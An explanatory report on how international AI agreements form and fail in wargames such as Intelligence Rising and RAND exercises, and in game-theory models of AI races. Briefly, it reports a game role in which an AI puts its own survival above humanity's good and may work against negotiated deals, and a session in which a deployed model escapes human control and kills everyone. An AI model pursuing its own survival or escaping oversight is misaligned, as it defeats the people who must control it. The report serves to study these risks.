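# What makes international AI agreements form, hold or collapse in wargames and simulations

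## How AI wargames work and what counts as an agreement in them

An AI wargame is an exercise in which people play governments and companies competing to build very advanced artificial intelligence, make decisions in those roles, and deal with the simulated consequences. Researchers, think tanks and policy groups have run these games since at least 2017, for audiences ranging from students to former senior officials. In a few games, the players reach an international agreement on AI, meaning a commitment between teams to limit the technology, share it or control it jointly. Many of those agreements break before the game ends. The situation the games simulate is mostly in the future, so researchers have no archive of treaties and negotiations to study. Games are one of the few ways to observe how people with opposed interests handle it.

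The game with the fullest public record is Intelligence Rising, developed by researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University. Its players head towards "radically transformative AI", the most advanced AI in the game, which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

### One game, from first turn to broken treaty

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of moves that recur across dozens of sessions of Intelligence Rising. The game below combines some of these moves, and no single group played it through in this order. It also gives one American company, Microsoft, moves that the paper divides between Microsoft and Alphabet.

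Four teams play the US government, the Chinese government, Microsoft and Tencent. In the first turn, Microsoft recruits researchers, Tencent funds university scholarships, and the US government tries to talk Microsoft into a common strategy. The China and Tencent players have already moved to one table and plan everything together, though nobody told them to. In the second turn, the Chinese government secretly breaks into Microsoft's networks to watch its research, while the US team spends much of its attention on an upcoming election. China then blockades Taiwan's semiconductor exports, which slows American AI research and provokes an American response. Global stability, scored out of 10, has fallen from 7 to 3.

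By the fourth turn, both sides are close to radically transformative AI. The two governments hurriedly draft a treaty, and the companies endorse it. Microsoft promises not to advance the frontier until all the safety research is complete. The facilitator, who runs the game, privately asks each team whether it will comply, and the Microsoft players say they will continue the research in secret. Chinese spies discover the project, China and Tencent launch a joint cyber operation to stop it or copy its results, and the treaty collapses. If Microsoft still manages to switch on its system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

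### Kinds of wargame

Military officers used wargames long before anyone else did. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) traces them to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, when two teams fought on a board that represented territory. Modern games also cover diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations, and these games often have no board.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort today's games by length. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players read a prompt, say what they would do, and explain why. A tabletop exercise lasts some hours, and players discuss and write their moves over several turns. Full-scale wargames run for days, sometimes more than a week, and need a large staff and months of preparation, sometimes a year or more. Nearly all the AI games with published results are tabletop exercises, which are cheap enough to repeat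 many times and short enough for busy people to attend, but represent the world in little detail.

Wargamers call deciding the results of players' moves adjudication. Decision games can often do without it, because players' answers have no consequences in the game. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator usually adjudicates alone. Bigger games may use a separate group, the "white cell", so that players have less reason to suspect the person running the session of bias. Matrix games use a table to weigh the resources behind each move. A treaty in a game has only the effect the adjudicator gives it, so even a clever clause does nothing if the adjudicator can't represent it.

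Games also differ in purpose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues adopt four purposes from a 2020 dissertation by the wargame researcher Bartels on games that inform policy. Organisers can use a game to learn how experts think a problem works, to compare what people decide under different conditions, to look for new options, or to judge players' choices against a standard. All four require the organisers to collect data systematically. Teaching games don't, because they succeed if the players leave with a better sense of the problem.

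Comparing conditions comes closest to an experiment. To test whether inspections make AI treaties last, a researcher would run the same scenario with many groups, give inspectors to half of them, and count the broken treaties in each half. Some organisers build research instruments into their games. The Hoover Institution (2023), a policy institute at Stanford University, surveyed the players of a fictitious US-China crisis set in 2026 before they saw the scenario, so that researchers could compare their answers with their later decisions. Intelligence Rising was built mainly to teach, and its designers regard what they learn from it about possible futures as a useful by-product of letting players try almost anything.

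### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The game began in July 2017 as a free-form exercise with hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles, from presidents and chief executives to campaigners and UN officials, and the facilitator decided on the spot what happened. Avin and colleagues counted more than 30 of these events, each with 3 to 70 participants. Topics included international agreements on AI, agreements between companies, espionage, hardware supply, and AI and religion. The sessions differed so much that the designers found it hard to see patterns. They wrote a structured version in 2019 and began adapting it for online play in spring 2020 because of the pandemic.

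The structured game has four teams, which play the United States, China, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). In the briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the organisers ask players to "try to embody the character" and act as that actor might. The designers chose these four roles after the years of free-form games, in which they also tried other actors. Those that neither did advanced AI research nor had the power to regulate it had few moves and rarely changed the outcome. Bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations therefore have no team in the standard game and cannot broker or sign a treaty.

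A turn stands for about two years and goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate, in the open or in private.
2. Each team settles on two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects. It does so without knowing what the others have chosen, and it may keep either kind of choice secret.
3. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, rolling dice where the result is uncertain.
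4. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, and the next turn begins.

A team can propose any policy action, such as a law, a blockade, a research institute, a bribe or a treaty, and the facilitator works out how likely it is to succeed. The limit of two actions makes attention scarce, as it is for real governments. A team that uses one to set up inspections has only one left for everything else over those two years.

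Each team accumulates and spends hard power (roughly military force), soft power (influence over others), cyber power (the ability to break into computer systems and defend its own) and a budget. The facilitator uses these four numbers to resolve the teams' actions. If the American team wants to nationalise an AI company, for example, the facilitator may call for a check on internal stability, which models opposition in Congress, or set the government's soft power against the company's, which models a fight in the courts. China faces an easier test for the same move because the designers think the Chinese state would meet less resistance.

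Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team needs before it can attempt the next. In the online version, the tree has one lane for AI that handles language and models the world, and another for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has numbered levels, and basic research at level 4 leads to either an agent that pursues goals of its own accord or a broad collection of AI services, both of which count as radically transformative. Teams can also turn their research into products and capabilities, such as autonomous cyber weapons, and invest in safety technologies. The 2020 version gave each organisation a stock of AI "talent" and let it roll one die for every unit it put into a project. In later versions, research capacity includes data and computing power as well as people.

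New technologies create "concerns", the game's term for harms such as unemployment or disinformation. Global stability falls if the teams don't use actions to address them. It also falls when the United States and China make adversarial moves against each other. Stability typically starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, so the last negotiations usually take place when it is already low. The United States also holds an election every second turn. The facilitator decides the result by rolling dice, taking into account the economy, unrest and foreign interference.

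Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes every team loses. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe. Several teams often deploy on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. A careful team can therefore lose because another team rushed, which gives all four teams a reason to bargain.

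The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that players would take the possibility of such rapid progress seriously and partly to keep the political background familiar. They write that the real pace later turned out to be closer to the game's than they had expected. The fast pace gives negotiators in the game only a few turns to reach a deal.

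### The 43 games and their players

Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their findings on 43 games, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, and drew 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups: seven each for university courses and for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, six each for student groups and for training courses, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurance companies and three for others. These games had 4 to 20 players, usually 8 to 12, so that two or three people shared a team.

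Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and one in Singapore. Eight were fully remote, and none took place in China. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in fifteen more, over half were training to do so. The players representing the Chinese government were mostly a few Europeans or Americans trying to think as it would.

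Shahar Avin (20 games), James Fox (19) and Ross Gruetzemacher (15) ran all the sessions, alone or together. They had also helped to design the game, and they wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who did not facilitate, so the main source on Intelligence Rising is an account by its makers. The three facilitators worked largely from memory. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the session and rating how far each of eleven themes had featured, including agreements between states or companies, but forms exist for 17 of the 43 games. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from that person's own sessions, asked for separate lists of answers to three broad questions, and then led a discussion in which the three grouped the answers. As a result, the paper uses phrases such as "often" or "in most games" and seldom gives a count.

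The game has kept changing. In 2023 the team added a "policy tree", which does for AI regulation what the technology tree does for research. The set of 43 games excludes every session that used it. A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay took over the game in 2024. The *Intelligence Rising* project page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describes five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, the company teams could be OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a session took four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make it even shorter had failed. The newer teams matter for agreements because players may assume that specialised AI developers like OpenAI and DeepSeek have different interests from a conglomerate like Tencent. No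 study comparable to the one on the 43 games covers these later sessions.

### The AI Futures exercise: a player for the AIs

The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research and reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. Its tabletop exercise keeps that timetable fixed and lets the players change everything else. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen people around a conference table, including people playing the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one person representing the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided the game. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months of the scenario, and the AI became more capable with each round.

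In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll at the end decides whether an advanced system turns out to have the wrong goals. In the AI Futures game, dice set the AI's values at the start, and a person then acts on them for the rest of the session. Adler played an AI that was not malicious but was to choose its own survival whenever that conflicted with what was right for humanity. A human playing the AI can make plans, offer help and exploit quarrels between governments, so players negotiating a deal have to reckon with a participant who may want it to fail.

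The organisers also run variants that fix a government's outlook in advance. In one, American leaders are unusually worried about AI and set out to lead an international pause. In another, China's leaders have that worry, while the United States and its companies behave roughly as people expect. Comparing these variants comes closer to testing how a government's outlook affects the outcome than a single open game does, though a handful of sessions with different players can't isolate the effect of one change.

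### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises: one government in the room

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a series of exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours and play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that prepares decisions for the president. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. The players need no preparation, and they speak for their department's interests without imitating any particular office-holder.

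The game has two turns, set 12 to 18 months in the future. In each turn, the players hear a briefing on a crisis, question an expert, discuss options their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. The crisis usually gets worse between turns. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the first turn deals with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Notetakers record what the players argue about and which capabilities and prepared plans they wish they had.

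RAND repeats each scenario with different people. By the autumn of 2025, Rich Girven of RAND had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at thirteen or fourteen players a session. According to the web page of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the number of simulations is now in the hundreds. Reports on individual scenarios continue to appear, such as *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Some players have held the jobs they play. One of the four Robot Insurgency sessions included three current or former principals and eight current or former government staff, while another consisted almost entirely of analysts from RAND or elsewhere, most of them junior. Few, if any, of the Intelligence Rising groups had as much government experience as the session with the principals.

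The exercises have no Chinese team. They are designed to show what the US government should prepare for, and briefings about China are enough for that purpose. But without a Chinese team, nobody can accept or reject an American offer on China's behalf.

Several other exercises from these years share this limitation. *No Man's Land*, a game from the American venture capital firm Lux Capital, gives its eight players roles in American AI companies, politics and defence. At the Space Transformation Summit, an industry conference, eight leaders played a four-round Lux Capital exercise as heads of AI companies or government bodies. The research organisation Aerospace describes it as a competition to outpace China. In Canada, a think tank called the Centre for International Governance Innovation held a full-day exercise with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. Its report, *AI National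 Security Scenarios*, explores possible futures and advises governments to prepare for the hardest of them. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a new exercise in which players would work out when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China, but proposes no exercise on what the two sides might agree through them.

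### What players can agree to

In this report, an agreement is a deal that restrains or pools AI development between teams that would otherwise compete. They might promise to stop before the last level of the technology tree, share safety research, accept common rules, or build the final system together. The parties can be states, companies or both. Many other deals don't meet this definition. For example, the US government and an American company might combine their cyber power to keep Chinese hackers out, or the company might build autonomous weapons in return for public money. These deals don't count because they help one side race.

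In the free-form games and the AI Futures exercise, an agreement is whatever terms two players settle in conversation, and it lasts as long as both keep making moves that fit it. The facilitator may ask how they intend to enforce it or announce that a third party objects. Players can write any clause they can think of, but this makes results hard to compare, because a "pause" may be a detailed plan for monitoring data centres in one session and a single sentence agreed before the final round in the next.

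In Intelligence Rising, the same kind of talk produces something closer to a treaty. The players still invent the terms, but the facilitator decides what the treaty changes in the game and whether the parties have the means to carry it out. Teams can also take secret actions, which allow them to break a treaty they have publicly signed. The others may find out through espionage, on the final turn, or never. Of the formats described here, this one is the most useful for studying how agreements end, because its written rules cover both signing and cheating. However, a facilitator who believes that treaties are fragile can unintentionally make them fragile in the game.

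In RAND's exercises, players can recommend seeking an agreement but cannot reach one. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players learned that China had started a 200-billion-dollar programme to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company believed it had already got there. Players who worried most about safety leaned towards an "entente" with China, even if it meant giving up some of America's lead. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Such discussions are good evidence of what would make American officials want a deal, but the six groups could only guess whether Beijing would have accepted one and what it would have asked for in return.

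## When restraint pays: the incentives behind an agreement

Whether Beijing or any other government would accept a deal depends on what it expects from racing and from holding back, and on what it thinks the other side will do. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, to write these expectations down and work out when restraint is the better choice.

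### The prisoner's dilemma

Take two states that can each race to build very advanced AI or hold back. Each state has four possible payoffs:

- T, if it races while the other holds back
- R, if both hold back
- P, if both race
- S, if it holds back while the other races

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and "sucker's payoff". The numbers in this table are only illustrations, since nobody has measured what a government would gain from winning an AI race.

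| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Race** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Racing brings a state 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races, so racing is better whatever the rival does. The same is true for any payoffs with T > R > P > S. Both states reason this way, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because a state that expects the other to keep the promise gains 2 by breaking its own. The Microsoft players who endorsed a treaty and carried on in secret were seeking T, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back.

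*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces a common argument against pausing AI to the prisoner's dilemma. The argument is that if we don't build it, a rival will, and that would be worse. This holds only if winning the race alone (T) is better than having no race (R).

### A shared catastrophe turns the race into an assurance game

Winning could be worse than holding back if the race itself is dangerous. Suppose that one racing state creates a risk r of a catastrophe in which each side loses L. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth T − rL on average, which is worse than mutual restraint once rL > T − R. In the example, T − R is 2, so if each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, any risk above 2% makes restraint the better reply to a restrained rival.

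If a rival races, the danger exists anyway. If a second racer adds nothing to it, racing yields P − rL and holding back yields S − rL. The expected loss is the same either way, so racing is better because P > S. Each side therefore wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It has two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice. Both sides hold back in one and race in the other. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race. One of the gains they see in cooperation is avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

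How much trust does restraint require? Let h be the probability that the rival holds back. Comparing the average results of the two choices, a state should hold back when

h(R − T + rL) > (1 − h)(P − S).

With the numbers above, h has to be more than one half if the expected loss rL is 3, but one ninth is enough if it is 10. Greater danger lowers the trust a state needs, but never to zero, because a state that is certain its rival will race still does better by racing.

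That last result depends on how the danger grows with the number of racers. If a second racer adds an expected loss greater than P − S, which is 1 in the example, holding back becomes the better reply even to a rival that races. A state that believed this would stop without a treaty. So two governments can agree that advanced AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether to stop, because one thinks a single racer creates all the danger and the other thinks each additional racer adds to it.

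Whether restraint pays depends on the size of the prize as well as the danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't end the ability of nuclear powers to destroy each other. If he is right, a winner could not simply dictate terms to the loser, so T would be smaller and a lower risk of catastrophe would be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

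### Keeping an agreement over time

The states in these examples choose once. Parties to a real agreement can watch each other and respond, so a state that cheats risks losing the other side's restraint later. Suppose the same choice comes up every year, and both sides hold back until one catches the other racing, after which both race forever. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger".

The discount factor δ is the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A low δ can mean that the state is impatient or that it doubts the game will last another year. The detection probability q is the chance in each year that the other side catches a state that cheats.

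Cheating for one year gains T − R at once. With probability q, it also costs R − P in every later year. A loss of R − P per year, starting next year, is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Complying therefore pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

Cheating for longer doesn't change the condition, because each extra year offers the same gain at the same risk. Keeping R = 3 and P = 1, it gives these results:

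| T | δ | Lowest q at which complying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | about 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.9 | 1 |

A patient state with a modest temptation to cheat complies even if inspectors would need nine years, on average, to catch it cheating. A state with the same temptation that cares half as much about next year as about this one complies only if detection is certain. The same is true of a patient state whose payoff from racing alone is 21. As the most advanced AI comes within reach, the payoff from racing alone (T) probably rises and the weight states give to the future (δ) probably falls, which fits the late defections in played games.

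S does not appear in the condition, because the state that cheats never receives it. S matters to the other side, which gets it every year until it discovers the cheating. A government that would be ruined by a single year of S may refuse to sign even if it expects inspections to catch cheating eventually.

A shared catastrophe changes the purpose of inspections. When rL is greater than T − R, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, so inspections are not needed to deter it. The state still needs evidence that its rival is holding back, which inspections can provide.

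The model assumes that each state is a single decision-maker that knows all the payoffs, that the payoffs never change, and that inspectors never accuse an honest party. If inspectors did make that mistake, one false alarm would start a permanent race under grim trigger. A permanent race also hurts the side that imposes it, which might prefer to negotiate again, and a state that expects this has less to fear from cheating. The model's most serious omission is that a state might win outright by cheating. If it could finish a decisive system before anyone noticed, the threat of a race would not deter it.

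### RAND's formal models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other adopts the technology later and receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either or both accelerate, both countries lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

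A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game if it is smaller. That coordination game has the same two equilibria as the assurance game.

Suppose, as an invented example, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. Coming first is worth 60 more than coming second, and accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, so the expected gain is 18. Restraint becomes stable once the shared cost exceeds 18. If the countries agreed to share the benefits so that the second one received 80, a cost above 6 would be enough. Negotiators can therefore try to narrow the gap between winning and losing even if they can't agree on how dangerous AGI is.

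In a second version, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and its arrival ends the game. Until then, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Abraham and colleagues' formula simplifies if these returns are the same at either pace and a country that accelerates once triggers a race in all later rounds. Restraint then lasts as long as the cost c is greater than the gain from accelerating multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. With a gain of 18 and a cost of 10, the single-choice game is a prisoner's dilemma, yet restraint holds as long as that chance is below about 56%. Above that level, restraint fails because the game will probably end before the rival can respond.

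The report concludes that the United States and China will keep accelerating as long as both believe the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. If both came to believe the risks were greater, their interests would allow cooperation, but they would still need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. In every version of the model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too.

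These results assume that the two countries have the same payoffs and see the risks in the same way. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations, and it may be the most damaging one for anyone designing a treaty. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently second. Suppose a treaty freezes the current ranking, so that the leader values mutual restraint at 4 and the runner-up values it at only 1.5, while T is 5 and P is 1 for both. Under the compliance condition with δ = 0.9, the leader complies if its chance of being caught is at least about 4% a year, while the runner-up complies only if its chance is at least 78%. If the runner-up values the treaty at 1.2, it won't comply even if it is certain to be caught.

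Salib proposes that the United States be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the model, any threat that makes refusal worse for the runner-up lowers P, the value of what it gets without an agreement. If P drops from 1 to 0 for the runner-up that values restraint at 1.5, the required chance of detection falls from 78% to 26%. The calculation ignores the possibility that a threatened state retaliates or stops negotiating.

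The outlook for cooperation is worse in RAND's second model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but when each side chooses only once, sabotage is its best choice whatever the other does. Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation to stop AGI from proliferating appear only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

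Root's result for repeated play reverses the usual one, in which future rounds give each side a reason to cooperate. The usual result requires a future long enough for punishment to matter, and a weapon that could settle the contest would remove that condition.

Sabotaging a rival's data centres may not be a state's best choice if the rival can retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that threats of sabotage are credible and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. If the threats are doubtful, the sabotage equilibrium is weaker, but the incentive to race remains.

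### Is mutual restraint rational for each state?

Legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI, the most advanced systems, is the rational choice for each state. The article appeared in November 2026 in *Just Security*, an online journal on law and security. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published there a day later, Martin and Kelly (2026) add that governments can constrain how these systems are developed and deployed in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

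The first claim depends heavily on the second. In the prisoner's dilemma too, mutual restraint is better for both states than a mutual race, but rational states race anyway because each can choose only its own restraint. Restraining itself is rational for a state if it trusts its rival and the shared danger outweighs the temptation to race, or if cheating is likely enough to be detected.

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks a pact could provide this confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, even if the two governments are not friends.

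Goldstein and Salib made an earlier argument for a truce, based on the balance of power, in Lawfare in March 2025. They wrote that the closer a race for a powerful military technology is, the more sense it makes to cooperate. If both superpowers get transformative AI at about the same time, neither can dominate the other. Without a deal, each side in a close race runs a large risk of losing. However, a little secret work could decide a close race, so the temptation to cheat can also be greater.

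Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, poses the hardest problem for the view that fear of catastrophe will stop the race. In Tan's model, two developers decide when to deploy AGI, and waiting gives them more time for safety research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) restates the result in terms of two thresholds: the value AGI must have before deploying it is worth the risk of disaster, and the value at which a developer would rather deploy first than let its rival do so.

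A larger potential disaster raises the first threshold. It doesn't change the second, because the disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally and so doesn't affect the comparison between leading and following. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where each developer deploys even though the expected result is negative. The region grows as the potential disaster gets worse. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", won't slow the race as long as the winner still takes everything.

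The same cancellation occurs in the assurance game when the rival is certain to race. The two analyses differ mainly in what each side expects to happen if it waits. In the assurance game, a state can expect its rival to wait too, while in Tan's game waiting lets the rival go first. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore strongest where each government can see that the other isn't about to deploy.

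Tan proposes two remedies. Private liability would make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, so that the loss no longer falls equally on leader and follower. It is less clear who could make a government pay damages after a disaster. Prize-sharing would make coming first less valuable, as raising B does in the model by Abraham and colleagues. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* suggests a voluntary scheme that would use money from the race's surplus to speed up safety research.

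### When safe behaviour spreads among many developers

The models so far have two players who calculate. Other simulations have a population of developers who mostly imitate those who succeed. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 developers with three strategies. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

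Developers meet in pairs and race through a fixed number of rounds. In each round they divide a market worth 4, and the one who finishes first wins a prize of 10,000. Safe work costs 1 per round. Unsafe work costs nothing and is faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example), but it can cause a disaster that wipes out the developer's earnings. Developers then tend to copy the strategies of more successful ones. The researchers varied the speed advantage, the risk of disaster, the length of the race and the chance that others discover unsafe work.

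In a short race, the prize outweighs all other payoffs. If all developers are unsafe, they all finish 1.5 times as fast, which makes up for the disasters as long as the risk is below 33%. Above that, they would be better off if everyone were safe. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when the risk exceeds 78%, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads even though it leaves all developers worse off. For a speed advantage s, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

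The copying strategy doesn't help in a short race, because a developer who starts safe against an unsafe rival falls behind in the first round and never catches up. It also doesn't help if a disaster hurts all the racers instead of only the one who caused it. More competitors make the problem worse, because it takes only one unsafe developer to beat the rest to the prize, and safe behavior no longer spreads at any level of risk.

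In long races, by contrast, the prize is so far away that income from each round matters more. Safe developers and copying developers take over unless both the risk of disaster and the chance of unsafe work being detected are low. This agrees with the compliance condition, in which a longer future and better detection both favour restraint. Han and colleagues don't recommend regulating every race, because in some long races the risk is so low that unsafe work would benefit everyone.

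In a related simulation, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development? (2025)*, press coverage takes the place of inspectors. Developers who cut corners lose their reputation with users, and safe products spread unless the coverage is unreliable, or following it or making products safe costs too much. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence (2026)*, a review, warns that most models of this kind assume a winner-takes-all race. Developers who test systems together or share profits face different incentives.

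*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) combines a newer simulation with an experiment on people. Two players choose safe or unsafe development each round. A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end wins 100 but may then lose everything. The probability of that loss rises with the player's share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each, so the risk of losing everything is the only reason to be careful.

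The simulated population has a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. At a maximum risk of 10%, developers who are always unsafe do best. At 60%, those who start unsafe and then copy take over, but when two of them meet, each copies the other's unsafe move until the race ends. Safe behaviour becomes dominant only at 90%, among developers who start safe and then copy. Their first move matters so much because two developers who start safe and copy each other stay safe.

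People were less sensitive to the risk. The 338 online participants in the analysis often chose unsafe development even when the risk was 90%, and did so no more often when it was 60%. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After both players had played safe, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but the result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the two predictions they had registered in advance both failed.

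Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven AI language models and extended it to as many as five players. Unlike in the simulation by Han and colleagues, adding competitors had no single effect, and the patterns differed from model to model. Some models could repeat the rules correctly but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Changing how they had to record their answers could also change their later choices, although the rules stayed the same. An unsafe move by such a model may therefore be a response to competition or a mistake about the game.

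## How players reach an agreement: timing, leverage and shared alarm

Players in a wargame don't see a payoff table, so they have to work out for themselves that restraint might benefit them. They also have to find terms the other side can accept before anyone deploys, and most groups never manage all of this.

### How often players agree, and when

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list international agreements among the recurring themes of their 43 games of Intelligence Rising. But they refer only to "the few games" with a deal to slow the most advanced AI or develop it jointly, and give no count. "Few" could mean three games (7%) or eight (19%).

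In the games that produced such a deal, the players saw early on that the technology could be dangerous and built trust over several turns. They paused before the final stage of research, and a team championed safety. Failed negotiations tended to begin in the endgame, the last turns before a team deploys, and the players ran out of time.

The rules partly explain this. Each team has only two policy actions per turn, so a government that wants both a treaty and an inspectorate may need a whole turn to create them. If it starts on the last turn, inspections begin too late, after the AI has arrived. By then, global stability is also low and the rival is most tempted to cheat. A pause before the final stage has the advantage that the technology tree shows everyone where that stage begins, although real AI research has no such chart.

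A team that champions safety from the start probably helps because it can alarm the others while they still have time to act. In the first turns, the teams have plenty of time to negotiate, but the danger is abstract. By the time everyone can see the danger, the game is usually near its end and one team is about to win.

This is only a plausible reading of the pattern, because the facilitators reported what came before the deals but not how often the same things came before failures. If a team championed safety in thirty games and only five ended in a deal, having a champion would not make a deal likely. Friendliness among the players may also lead to both trust and treaties, in which case the trust didn't cause the treaty.

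A game in Paris had almost none of these favourable features. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes twelve players, among them former government officials, academics and AI researchers, with Gruetzemacher as moderator. Within an hour, the US team had blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator judged had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Research breakthroughs then put human-level AI within reach by 2027, and no team spent anything on safety research that turn. The moderator told the players that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time, and that the world might stand a chance if they worked together. They kept racing because each team distrusted the others' intentions. In 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and it escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

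The Paris players all heard the warning together, so each team knew of the danger and that its rivals had been told too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. RAND, which modeled the race, suggests that governments will need ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. The players had something close to that knowledge but no way to coordinate. They may also have taken the warning as the moderator's opinion or as part of the drama.

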